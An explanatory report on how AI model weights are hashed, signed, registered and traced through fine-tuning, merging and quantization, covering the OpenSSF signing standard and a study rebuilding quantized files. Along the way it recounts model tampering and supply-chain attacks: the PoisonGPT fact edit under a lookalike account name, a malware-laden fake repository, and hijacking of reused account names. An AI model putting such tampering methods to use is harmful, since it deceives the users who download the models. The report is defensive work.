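# Signing, registering and identifying AI model weights

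## Weight files, hashes, signatures and registries

An AI model's weights are the numbers the model learned in training. A large language model has billions of them. Its developer stores them in one or more files, and anyone with those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Identifying weights means working out which model a file holds, who published it, whether a public authority has registered or approved it, and whether it is derived from another model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states the core of the subject as two questions: "What model is this?" and "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?"

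Governments have begun to keep registries, which are official lists of models or of the companies responsible for them. A registry can constrain the use of weights only if somebody checks weight files against it. The obvious candidates are the companies that store weights for download or run them for customers. Their ability to do this, and how often they would miss a retrained or compressed version of a listed model, depend on what a weight file contains and how it changes when people modify the model.

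### What is in a weight file

Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models, created safetensors, a common format for weight files. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* sets out the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, a piece of text that lists every tensor (a block of numbers, such as a table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns) by name, with its number type, shape and position. The numbers themselves follow the header. The header has room for free-form notes, but the format doesn't require it to name the developer or the parent model.

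Most compressed models for personal computers are distributed in another format, GGUF, which packs everything a program needs to load the model into a single file. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, has standard fields for the model's name, author, organisation and licence, and for the person who compressed it. These fields are optional; the required ones cover technical matters such as the model's architecture. Whoever writes the file can enter anything in the optional fields, so a name in the header is only as reliable as the person who entered it.

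### How one model becomes another

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from a fully open-source model, because most developers who release weights keep back the training data and pipeline. They also stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, because the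 copies are on other people's machines.

Once weights are public, people modify them. A model made from another model's weights is called a derivative, and there are several ways to make one.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, which changes its existing weights. Some people publish only the changes, as an adapter, which is a small file that a program applies to the original weights when it loads them.

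Merging needs no training at all. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a merged model as roughly a weighted sum of its parents,

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ,

where each xᵢ stands for one parent's numbers and the shares αᵢ add up to one. If a given position holds 0.50 in the first parent and 0.60 in the second, a merge in the proportion 70 to 30 holds 0.53. A common variant starts from a shared base model B and adds a scaled version of whatever each fine-tune Wᵢ changed, so that W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B).

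Pruning deletes weights that contribute little, or sets them to zero. Quantization keeps the weights but stores each in fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes a scheme for GGUF files in which a program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and replaces each weight with a small whole number that, multiplied by the scale, is close to the original value. In a simplified case with a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.32, −0.18 and 0.71 become 3, −2 and 7, and the running model reads them back as 0.3, −0.2 and 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir put a model with seven billion weights at roughly 15 GB in its usual form and a 4-bit version of one such model, Mistral-7B, at 4.4 GB. Hugging Face suggests that developers post quantized versions in a separate repository for users with limited computing power.

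In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" without using the teacher's weights, so the student shares none of them. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore treat distillation as undetectable by any comparison of weights. If the student started as a third party's open-weight model, a comparison will link it to that model but not to the teacher.

| What someone does | What happens to the numbers | Same hash as the original file? | What a comparison of weights can find |
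|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the file exactly | Nothing | Yes | Identity |
| Fine-tunes | Some or all of them shift | No | Usually a close resemblance |
| Merges | Each becomes a mixture of the parents' values | No | A resemblance to each parent |
| Prunes | Some disappear or become zero | No | A resemblance in what remains |
| Quantizes | Each is rounded | No | A close resemblance |
| Distils | A separate set comes out of training | No | Nothing of the teacher |

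The easiest way to learn a model's parentage is to check what its uploader declared. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader can name one or more base models, and the site labels the relation as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version. The field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir count 2.9 million model repositories on the site as of July 2026, and they cite an earlier measurement by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60 per cent of models had no documented parent.

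### Hashes, signatures, certificates and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits whether the input is a single byte or many gigabytes (IEEE, *Cryptographic Hash Function*). People usually write the result as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result, according to NIST's glossary entry *Digital Fingerprint*.

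A toy weight file that contains only one weight, the digit 2, has a SHA-256 hash beginning `d4735e3a265e16ee`. Changing the 2 to a 3 alters one bit of the file, and the hash then begins `4e07408562bedb8b`. Nobody could tell from the two hashes that the files were almost the same. The same is true of a real weight file with billions of numbers, and the hash changes even if the edit doesn't affect a weight. The safetensors format allows blank spaces at the end of the header, so anyone can add one and get a file with a new hash that holds exactly the same model.

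A hash lets a user confirm that a download matches what the developer posted. It doesn't protect against someone who breaks into the developer's page and replaces both the file and its hash. The developer needs a signature to guard against that. The developer generates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. A program combines the secret key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. If a model has many files, the developer lists them with their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.

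The checker also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement, normally from an organisation the checker already trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular person or company. Publishers can also sign their own certificates, but then the checker needs some other reason to believe them. A public log is a list of certificates or signatures that anyone can read and that its keeper can add to but cannot rewrite without being noticed. If a thief obtains a false certificate in a company's name and it goes into the log, the company can find it there. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a tool for signing models that works with plain key pairs, self-signed certificates or Sigstore, a public signing service. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature when a model arrives at a hub, when someone deploys it and when someone uses it as input for another model.

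A valid signature on a derivative model identifies the signer but does not show that the file is a faithful conversion of the original. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest party who quantizes a model and plants a hidden flaw in it can sign the result just as validly as an honest one.

### What hubs, inference hosts and cloud providers can see

A model hub such as Hugging Face stores weights and distributes them. It has the file, so it can compute the hash, read the header, check a signature and compare the weights with those of other models, but it can't see what happens to the file after someone downloads it.

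An inference host runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. The host has the weight file, which it needs to load the model, and can observe the running model and customers' requests. Customers see only outputs, so if they doubt that the host is running the model it advertises, they have to use a behavioural test, which compares two models by their answers alone.

A cloud provider rents out machines, and the customer decides what runs on them. According to Heim, Fist and colleagues in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), the provider has at least billing records and basic data on how its hardware is working. From these it can probably tell training from ordinary use and estimate how much computing a customer has consumed. It needs access to the customer's code and data to learn finer details, such as which data went into training or whether the customer ran a particular safety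 evaluation. Identifying the loaded weights would seem to require the same access. Yet in one of the paper's own examples of enforcement, a provider refuses to deploy an unlicensed model, which it could do only if it knew which model it was. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which hardware lets a customer prove a fact about a workload without exposing the rest, could eventually let providers verify such details, though they say it needs more research.

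Proposals to put the checkpoint at distribution platforms respond to the limits of relying on developers. A developer that withholds dangerous weights does not bind other developers, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found that developers' safety practices differ widely and that no standards are commonly adopted. Most copies, however, seem to pass through a few companies. Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms the natural point for access controls and name Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope among the sites where oversight happens. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, had earlier explored how such sites could act as a "regulatory access point". Heim and colleagues add precedents from outside computing: airlines must verify passengers and deny boarding in certain cases, and banks must keep records and act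 against illicit flows of money. The share of copies that goes through the big platforms is hard to establish because nobody publicly counts transfers between private disks. Casper and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. A checkpoint would therefore be better at limiting easy access than at stopping a determined group that already holds the weights.

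### Three questions a check can ask

Discussion of "verifying" a model tends to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

A signature shows who published a weight file, provided that the checker trusts the certificate behind it. The checker can't infer anything about the publisher from a missing signature, because an honest publisher may not sign.

*Is it on an approved list?* The host needs a registry whose entries it can match with files. If an entry contains the hashes of the approved files, a computer can do the matching. If it contains only a company and a product name, somebody has to decide whether the file is that product, and the name in the header is poor evidence for the reasons above.

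*Did someone make it from a restricted model?* Here, "restricted" means only that a law, a licence or an official order bars the model from some use.

In practice, the evidence that one model derives from another is the uploader's declaration, a lineage test, a behavioural test or re-derivation. A lineage test compares two models' weights to estimate whether one came from the other. Re-derivation repeats a conversion, such as quantization, and checks that the result matches the published file bit for bit. Declarations are the weakest evidence. Tse and colleagues report that people who upload derivatives of a model do not reliably keep the original's use restrictions.

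The answers can differ. For example, a reputable company can sign a fine-tune of a model it had no right to use, and an anonymous account can post an exact copy of an approved model.

### Allowlists and denylists

A host that uses an allowlist may carry only what is on the list, while a host that uses a denylist must refuse what is on the list and may carry everything else. Uploaders have different incentives under the two systems, and hosts need different evidence.

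Under an allowlist, a plain hash or a signature is good evidence because the uploader wants the file to match and gains nothing by altering an approved file so that it fails the check. But the rule burdens harmless derivatives, since every fine-tune and every quantized version has its own hash and would need its own entry, on platforms that may receive thousands of new models a day. A regulator could extend approval to anything made from an approved model, but the host would then need proof of descent, and a model made from an approved one could still be unsafe. Casper and colleagues say that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on innocent data can weaken safeguards.

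The uploader of a banned model wants to avoid matching a denylist, and can defeat a list of hashes by adding a single blank space to the file's header. The host therefore has to recognise altered copies, which requires a lineage test and a decision about how much resemblance is too much. Such a test can miss a disguised copy or wrongly flag an innocent developer's model. Bin Adil and Aamir consider false accusations the worse error and set their thresholds to avoid them, which means missing more copies. An authority worried about a truly dangerous model might well accept more false accusations in order to miss fewer copies. The choice is harder at scale. On a hub with 2.9 million repositories, nearly all unrelated to the banned model, a test that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 2,900 false accusations.

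Denylists and allowlists differ most clearly in how they handle distilled models. A student distilled from a banned teacher passes any denylist based on weights, because its weights don't resemble the teacher's. An allowlist blocks the student until somebody approves it, and the host doesn't need to know which model was the teacher.

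## How the OpenSSF standard signs a model

### Lookalike names and reused names

People usually fetch a model from a hub by its name, and names are easy to imitate. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* with GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change a single fact in the weights, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It answered other questions as before. On ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent, so screening uploads with that test would not have flagged it. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the h. Hugging Face disabled the page after they announced what they had done. A copy last updated on 2 July 2023 remained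 under the name of their company, Mithril Security.

Huynh and Hardouin thought the false name was a fairly weak trick because it works only on users who overlook a missing letter, but criminals have tried it anyway. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a page that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its documentation almost word for word. The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer is almost certain that someone inflated the figure. The harm came from a script in the repository that downloaded a program to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

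An attacker can sometimes use the correct name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. If the owner only deleted the account, requests for its models fail until an attacker takes the name, and users may notice. It is worse if the owner first transferred the models to a new account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so they keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests return the attacker's model, with no interruption to warn users.

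Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running models. Vertex AI offered some Hugging Face models whose owners had deleted their accounts, and still marked them as verified for deployment. They registered the name of one deleted account, uploaded a model containing hidden code under the original model's name, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code gave them access to the container running the model. The attack also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that fetched models by names anyone could claim. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models with missing owners.

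Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano's research group at Palo Alto Networks, advises developers to tie each reference to a particular commit (a fixed version of the repository) or to keep their own copy of the model. These measures protect someone who has already picked a good version. Someone downloading a model for the first time can't use them to check whether it really comes from EleutherAI, but a signature can help.

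### Signing and checking one model

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format treats a model as a folder of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model from IBM. Its folder contains the weights, a configuration file and other files a program needs to run the model. The signer downloads the folder from Hugging Face, removes a hidden subfolder containing the repository's version history, and runs the signing program.

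The program first hashes the files. Large models get a separate hash for every file. According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, this lets a computer hash several files at once and lets users check only the files they need, which is useful when a repository offers the same weights in two formats. For extremely large models, the program can also split a file and hash each part.

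The program then lists the file paths and their hashes in the manifest. If the toy weight file containing only the digit 2 came with a configuration file containing only the digit 1, the manifest would look like this, with the hashes cut to their first 16 characters:

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| `config.json` | `6b86b273ff34fce1` |
| `model.safetensors` | `d4735e3a265e16ee` |

CoSAI adds that the program can put the manifest in a standard form and compute a "root hash" from it, a single short value that other documents can use to refer to the whole model.

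Next, the program turns the manifest into a statement it can sign, using in-toto, a format for statements about software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject (the files it concerns, with their hashes), a label for its type, and a "predicate", which holds whatever the signer wants to assert about the subject. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the subject of a model signature is the list of file paths and hashes, and the label marks the statement as a model signature. The project plans to use the predicate for the contents of model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models.

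The program signs the statement and puts it in an envelope with the signature. It then adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything in one file, named `model.sig` by default. This file sits beside the model, so signing doesn't change the weights. CoSAI prefers a separate file because putting the signature inside the weight file would require changes to every model format, and new formats keep appearing. The drawback is that anyone can delete the signature file and still have a working model.

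To verify the model, a user runs the program again on the downloaded folder. The program checks the signature on the statement, reads the expected hashes, computes new ones from the files on disk, and compares the two. In Red Hat's example, the untouched Granite folder passes. Red Hat then deletes `config.json`, and the check fails with a message about a signature mismatch, although the weights are unchanged.

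If an attacker changes the toy model's weight from 2 to 3, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the manifest, the hashes match, but the publisher's signature is no longer valid for the statement. The attacker can then sign the new manifest with a different key, so that the hashes match and the signature is valid. The check can catch this only if the user knows whose signature to look for.

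Red Hat points out that if each file were signed separately, someone could combine files from different releases and every file would still pass. A single signature over the whole list avoids this problem. The manifest covers scripts as well as weights. If OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter, a copy with an extra script would have contained a file missing from OpenAI's manifest, and CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject uploads for that reason. Google (2025) lists other ways an attacker might tamper with a model, including slightly changing the weights, hiding a trigger in the architecture or putting malicious code in the saved file. Each of these changes a hash, so the check fails whichever method the attacker uses. It also fails after harmless changes, including quantization.

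### Whose key, and whom the verifier trusts

OMS supports several kinds of key. It uses the same hashing and file format for all of them, but each requires the verifier to trust different people.

| Kind of key | What the verifier needs | Whom the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | Whoever supplied that key, and the publisher to keep the secret key safe |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate | The same people, because nobody else vouches for the certificate |
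| Certificate from an authority | The authority's own certificate and the publisher's name | The authority to have checked who the publisher is, and the publisher to keep the secret key safe |
| Sigstore | The publisher's login name and login provider | The login provider, Sigstore, and the publisher to keep the account safe |

A publisher who signs with a bare key has to get the public key to users by a route that an attacker doesn't control. A thief who copies the secret key can sign anything in the publisher's name until users learn to stop accepting the key. The publisher can reduce this risk by keeping the secret key on a hardware device, which the signing program also supports.

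A certificate ties the key to a name, but the verifier still has to get a genuine certificate. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructs users to download one from NVIDIA's own server. NVIDIA also supplies the model and the signature, so an intruder with enough control over its servers could replace all three. The check would then succeed for a user who downloaded all three after the break-in, but fail for one who used a certificate saved beforehand.

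With Sigstore, a company doesn't have to look after a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a company signs a model it has just trained. An employee logs in with an ordinary account, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or the company's automated training system identifies itself in a similar way. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a key to that login and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into Sigstore's public log. The signature file includes proof of the log entry and its time, so a verifier can confirm the signing years later, even though the certificate expired soon afterwards.

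The verifier now relies on the login provider to let in only the right person, and on Sigstore to issue certificates correctly and keep its log honestly. Anyone who breaks into the publisher's account can sign as the publisher. The public log reveals this only if somebody is watching it, so Sigstore advises publishers to monitor it for their own names and is developing a tool to do so.

OpenSSF recommends Sigstore but doesn't require it. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, explains on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that many companies don't use Sigstore yet, and some want to add models to their existing system for signing ordinary software rather than replace it.

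### Knowing whose signature to expect

The verification program has no default publisher, so to check a Sigstore signature, the user must enter both the identity that should have signed and the login provider that should have confirmed it. IBM tells users of its Granite models to expect the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service. The provider matters because another login service might let somebody else claim that address.

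If Huynh and Hardouin had signed their edited model with an account opened in the name of "EleuterAI", the check would have succeeded for a user who took the expected address from the fake page, but failed for one who already knew EleutherAI's real address. The criminals behind the false Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's documentation, and a similar attacker could just as easily copy a publisher's verification instructions and change the address. The attacker could also leave the model unsigned, and a user who wasn't expecting a signature wouldn't notice that it was missing.

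Google argued in 2023 that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to the attacker. This is true for users who know the real publisher's identity and require the signature to match it. Other users can trace the signature only to a login account, which the attacker may have opened just for the attack.

Signatures protect better against reused account names. An attacker who takes over an old name on Hugging Face doesn't get the old owner's key or email account, so a company that recorded the original publisher's signing identity would reject the replacement model. But if the publisher also let its internet domain lapse, someone could buy the domain and receive mail at the old address, which might be enough to log in as the publisher.

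CoSAI claims that signing "completely eliminated" the danger of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model.

That holds for users who run the check themselves using an identity they got from somewhere other than the hub. A hub can also run the check and show a badge on the model's page. This is easier for users, but those who rely on the badge are trusting the hub again.

A company that serves models to customers can check signing identities more easily than an individual can. It could keep a list of the publishers it deals with and the identity each one signs with, and automatically check every new model against the list. A public registry could supply the same information if each developer's entry included its signing identity.

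### From version 1.0 to the current release

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing program in April 2025, after about a year of work by Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) noted in the announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had meant to produce. The program's developers had tried several signature formats and kept one for the release. Some early users had already adopted a different one, and Maruseac says the change caused them compatibility problems.

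In June 2025 the group published the signature format as a separate specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it. OpenSSF's program is written in Python, but companies that use other languages can follow the specification to write programs that read and produce the same signature files.

CoSAI's paper followed in September 2025 and recommends OMS. Maruseac was one of its editors and another came from NVIDIA, so the recommendation isn't independent. The paper is more useful for its description of three kinds of claim that people might sign. An integrity claim ties a model to its hash. A provenance claim describes how someone made the model and from what. A property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. OMS signatures currently cover the integrity claim, and CoSAI expects later releases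 to support signed provenance.

Version 1.1 came out in October 2025 and added support for hardware keys. Sigstore's page for version 1.1.1, dated 10 October 2025, still classes the software as "alpha", an early stage of development. In July 2026 Maruseac said that version 1.2 would arrive soon and that the group was working on version 2. Version 2 is meant to let one file hold many signed statements about a model. The current format allows only one predicate per file, so a model that changed many times before release could end up with a few weight files and dozens of signature files.

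### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in adopting the standard. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025, shortly before OpenSSF released version 1.0, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Sigstore dates this to July 2025, perhaps because it counts from the public announcement. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and users can download the signature and verify it themselves.

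NVIDIA's signatures also cover models that other companies developed. The worked example in its instructions is Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained and NVIDIA distributes in its own package. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published the files. The user has to trust NVIDIA that they contain Meta's model, because the signature is not linked to anything Meta signed.

IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that later versions may not be compatible. IBM leaves users to check the signatures, and they must first make sure they haven't added, removed or modified any file in the folder.

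Google is working on signing for Kaggle, its site for data science and models. In 2025 HiddenLayer described Google as still prototyping. In July 2026 Maruseac described a design in which Kaggle's upload software signs a model when someone uploads it, and Kaggle's servers verify the signature. He said his group had "been working with Kaggle" to add this, so it is unclear how many of the site's models have signatures. A signature made at upload also can't reveal anything that went wrong earlier. Unit 42 found that Kaggle offered several models from Hugging Face whose original account names anyone could register.

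Hugging Face doesn't appear to verify OMS signatures. In April 2025 Red Hat mentioned integration with Hugging Face only as a future possibility. In July 2026 Maruseac named NVIDIA and Kaggle as the hubs that had adopted signing, and listed adoption by hubs among the work still to do. A developer can put a signature file in a Hugging Face repository, but users have to know it is there and how to verify it.

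Many users never download a model deliberately. Maruseac mentions Ollama, a program that fetches a model in the background the first time someone runs a script that needs it. He would like such tools to check signatures, and he suggests PyTorch and other software for running models might one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification.

The time needed to check signatures is unlikely to deter hosts. NVIDIA's catalogue lists one version of Llama 3.1 at 131 GB. A machine that hashes 1 GB per second would take a little over two minutes to process it, and a host would normally do this once for each copy it stores. The greater difficulty is that so few publishers sign their models that a host refusing every unsigned one today would turn away a great many legitimate models.

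### Could a regulator sign an approval?

The main objection to relying on signatures is that they identify a model's publisher but don't show that the model is safe or that anyone has approved it. CoSAI accepts this and says signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If EleutherAI itself had made the Gagarin edit, its signature on the model would still have been valid. Maruseac adds that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. PoisonGPT suggests that even running the model may not reveal the problem unless users happen to ask about something that was changed.

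A signature protects a model only against changes made after signing. NVIDIA signs just before publication. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model between then and publication. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with a saved copy of the model, from which training later resumed. Signing the finished model would not have revealed that tampering.

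These limits apply to a publisher's signature, but other parties can sign statements about the same files. CoSAI says they can add their own claims about a model's capabilities as separate attestations. A regulator that had approved a version of Granite could hash the files and get the same root hash as IBM. It would write a statement with that hash as its subject and the approval as its predicate, including the permitted uses and an expiry date, and sign it with its own key. A host would then compute the root hash from the files on its disk and look for a statement from the regulator about that hash.

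This would also make it easier to know whose signature to expect. The host would need to recognise only one regulator's key instead of hundreds of publishers' keys, and could check an approved model even if its developer had never signed it. CoSAI already envisages companies setting rules so that their systems accept statements only from named signers.

Vertex AI shows why an approval should refer to a hash. Google's mark meant that Google had verified a model for deployment, but the mark was attached to the model's name. When Saraf and Balassiano took over the name, their own model inherited the mark. An approval tied to the root hash of the original files would not have matched the replacement.

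A signed approval stays valid even if the regulator later changes its mind, so the regulator would need to publish a list of withdrawn approvals, and hosts would need to check it. Short expiry dates would help, but approvals would then need frequent renewal. Warnings are harder to attach to a model than approvals, because an uploader has a reason to delete a warning but not an approval. For version 2, Maruseac's group has considered a file with one signed statement on each line, and he acknowledges that somebody could delete a line. Signed statements distributed with a model therefore suit an allowlist, but a host enforcing a denylist would have to get the warnings directly from the regulator.

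No regulator or independent evaluator appears to sign approvals of this kind yet. CoSAI puts signed information about a model's properties and compliance at the highest of its three maturity levels, well above the basic signatures that NVIDIA and IBM produce. A regulator wouldn't have to wait for version 2, because the in-toto format already accepts other types of statement and an approval could be a separate file. The regulator would have to decide exactly what it was approving, and hosts would have to start checking for the file.

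The same method could record where a model came from. Maruseac gives the example of a signed statement that one model is a quantized version of another. Such a statement is only as reliable as its signer. CoSAI responds that users can stop trusting a signer they catch making a false claim. That may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it would do little to stop someone from taking another developer's weights, deleting the signature file, and signing the same weights under a new name.

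## Why a signature on the original does not cover the quantized copy

IBM's signature on Granite covers the files IBM released. People who run Granite on their own computers usually want a smaller GGUF version, and they often download one that somebody outside IBM quantized. The smaller file has a different hash, so IBM's signature can't confirm that it holds Granite. To check, someone has to quantize IBM's weights again and compare the result with the downloaded file. Liu and Tsai studied the most popular GGUF files on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could do this.

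### Rebuilding software to check it

Ordinary software has the same problem. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that people run. A signature on the source code doesn't show that a particular binary came from it, because whoever compiled it could have added something. The reproducible-builds movement tries to ensure that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bytes. Others can then check the binary, so users don't have to trust the person who compiled it. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which over 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical.

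Many differences between two builds of a program are incidental, such as the time of compilation or the name of a folder, and developers can strip them out. Where the computer's setup affects the result, Debian records that setup in a small file so that others can recreate it. Re-derivation applies this method of recording the setup to quantization, because two honest conversions of the same model can differ in the weights themselves, and stripping out incidental details would not remove those differences.

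### How a 4-bit file stores weights

Most of the files in Liu and Tsai's study use block quantization, which stores one scale for each block of weights and a small whole number, called a code, for each weight. A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, and two codes fit in a byte. The formats can also store a minimum value for each block, which the example below leaves out.

The quantizing program searches for the scale that reproduces a block's weights most closely. For a block of four weights, for example, it might compare scales of 0.10 and 0.12.

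| Original weight | Code at scale 0.10 | Value read back | Code at scale 0.12 | Value read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.22 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.24 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | −3 | −0.36 |
| 0.71 | 7 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.72 |

With either scale, the errors on the four weights are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. The squared errors add up to 0.0015, so the two scales tie in exact arithmetic. But a computer rounds at every step, so one total may come out slightly smaller, and the program then picks that scale. The choice changes the stored scale and the last weight's code, and therefore the file's hash.

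### Five things that determine the file

Liu and Tsai write the quantized file Q as the output of a conversion T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the set of full-precision weights that goes into the conversion. For GGUF files this is normally a 16-bit GGUF version that the quantizer (the person or company making the smaller file) produced from the developer's release.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor.
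- C is the calibration data. The quantizer can run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most, and save the result as an "importance matrix". The search for scales then gives more weight to errors in those places.
- M covers everything in the file apart from the weights, such as the metadata and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads.
- E is the build environment: the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic.

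A developer's signature covers the original weights and whatever else the developer released with them. Whoever later quantizes the model chooses the recipe, the calibration data and the environment, so nobody can predict the quantized copy's hash from the signed files alone.

### The 200 most popular repositories

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai listed the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each repository, preferably in the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M, and read only its header, which meant downloading 8 to 16 MB per file rather than several gigabytes. They then checked whether an outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and any importance matrix, and whether the publisher had recorded the program version and build environment.

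None of the 198 repositories met all the conditions, but for 148 of them, or 75 per cent, an outsider could get both the weights and the calibration data. That figure is generous because it counts weights in any repository that the publisher names as the base model, and for a fine-tuned model those are the parent's weights. If the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111.

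The zero is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no standard field for the program version or the build environment, so no header could have passed. Liu and Tsai therefore searched the model cards as well. Nineteen listed the release of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for quantizing and running GGUF models, and 18 of these came from two publishers with standard templates. No card listed the compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting used for the conversion. Sixty mentioned hardware such as Apple's processors, but only for running the model.

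The census therefore measures what publishers disclose. An outsider might still succeed by guessing the missing settings and trying several until the hashes match.

### An attempt to rebuild eight files

Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories from a publisher called bartowski, who discloses more than most. One held Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the others held three sizes of Qwen3.5, all open-weight models from Alibaba. Each repository included a full-precision file and an importance matrix, and its model card named the llama.cpp release. They tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each repository, eight in all. They compared the tensors and ignored the metadata, because llama.cpp writes the name of a local folder into it.

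The information on the cards was enough to reproduce only one file out of eight, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B. Two missing details explained most of the failures. The first was the recipe, meaning the format used for each tensor. The cards for the Qwen3.5 models listed a preset, such as Q4_K_M, but the publisher had departed from it for 75 to 100 tensors, keeping some at 32 bits and storing others in 5, 6 or 8 bits. A checker can copy the recipe from the header of the finished file, which lists the format of every tensor. The second missing detail was a compiler setting for arithmetic. The table shows how many of the 335 tensors in the smallest model's 4-bit file matched on an arm64 processor, the type in recent Macs.

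| Arithmetic setting | With the standard preset | With the publisher's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler's default | 140 | 193 |
| Changed setting | 260 | 335 |

With both the recipe and the right arithmetic, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on an x86 processor, the type in most Windows computers. They only had to add the recipe there, because the x86 build already used the right arithmetic by default. On arm64 they reproduced five. Two of the three failures differed from the published files only in a single tensor, where blocks of zeros had different codes. Those two rebuilt models contained exactly the same numbers as the published ones, but a hash comparison would have rejected them.

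Only the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B failed on both processors. Its publisher had used an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the processor of the machine it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations and matched at most 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

Liu and Tsai got better results with the smallest Qwen3.5 model, reproducing none of its 23 quantized versions from the model cards alone but all 23 once they added the recipe. For a newer IBM Granite model, the number of matching tensors rose from 263 to all 363. These files also all came from bartowski, so the trial can't show how often re-derivation would work across Hugging Face. Liu and Tsai claim only that at least three of the 198 files in their census would pass if a checker were willing to guess the environment.

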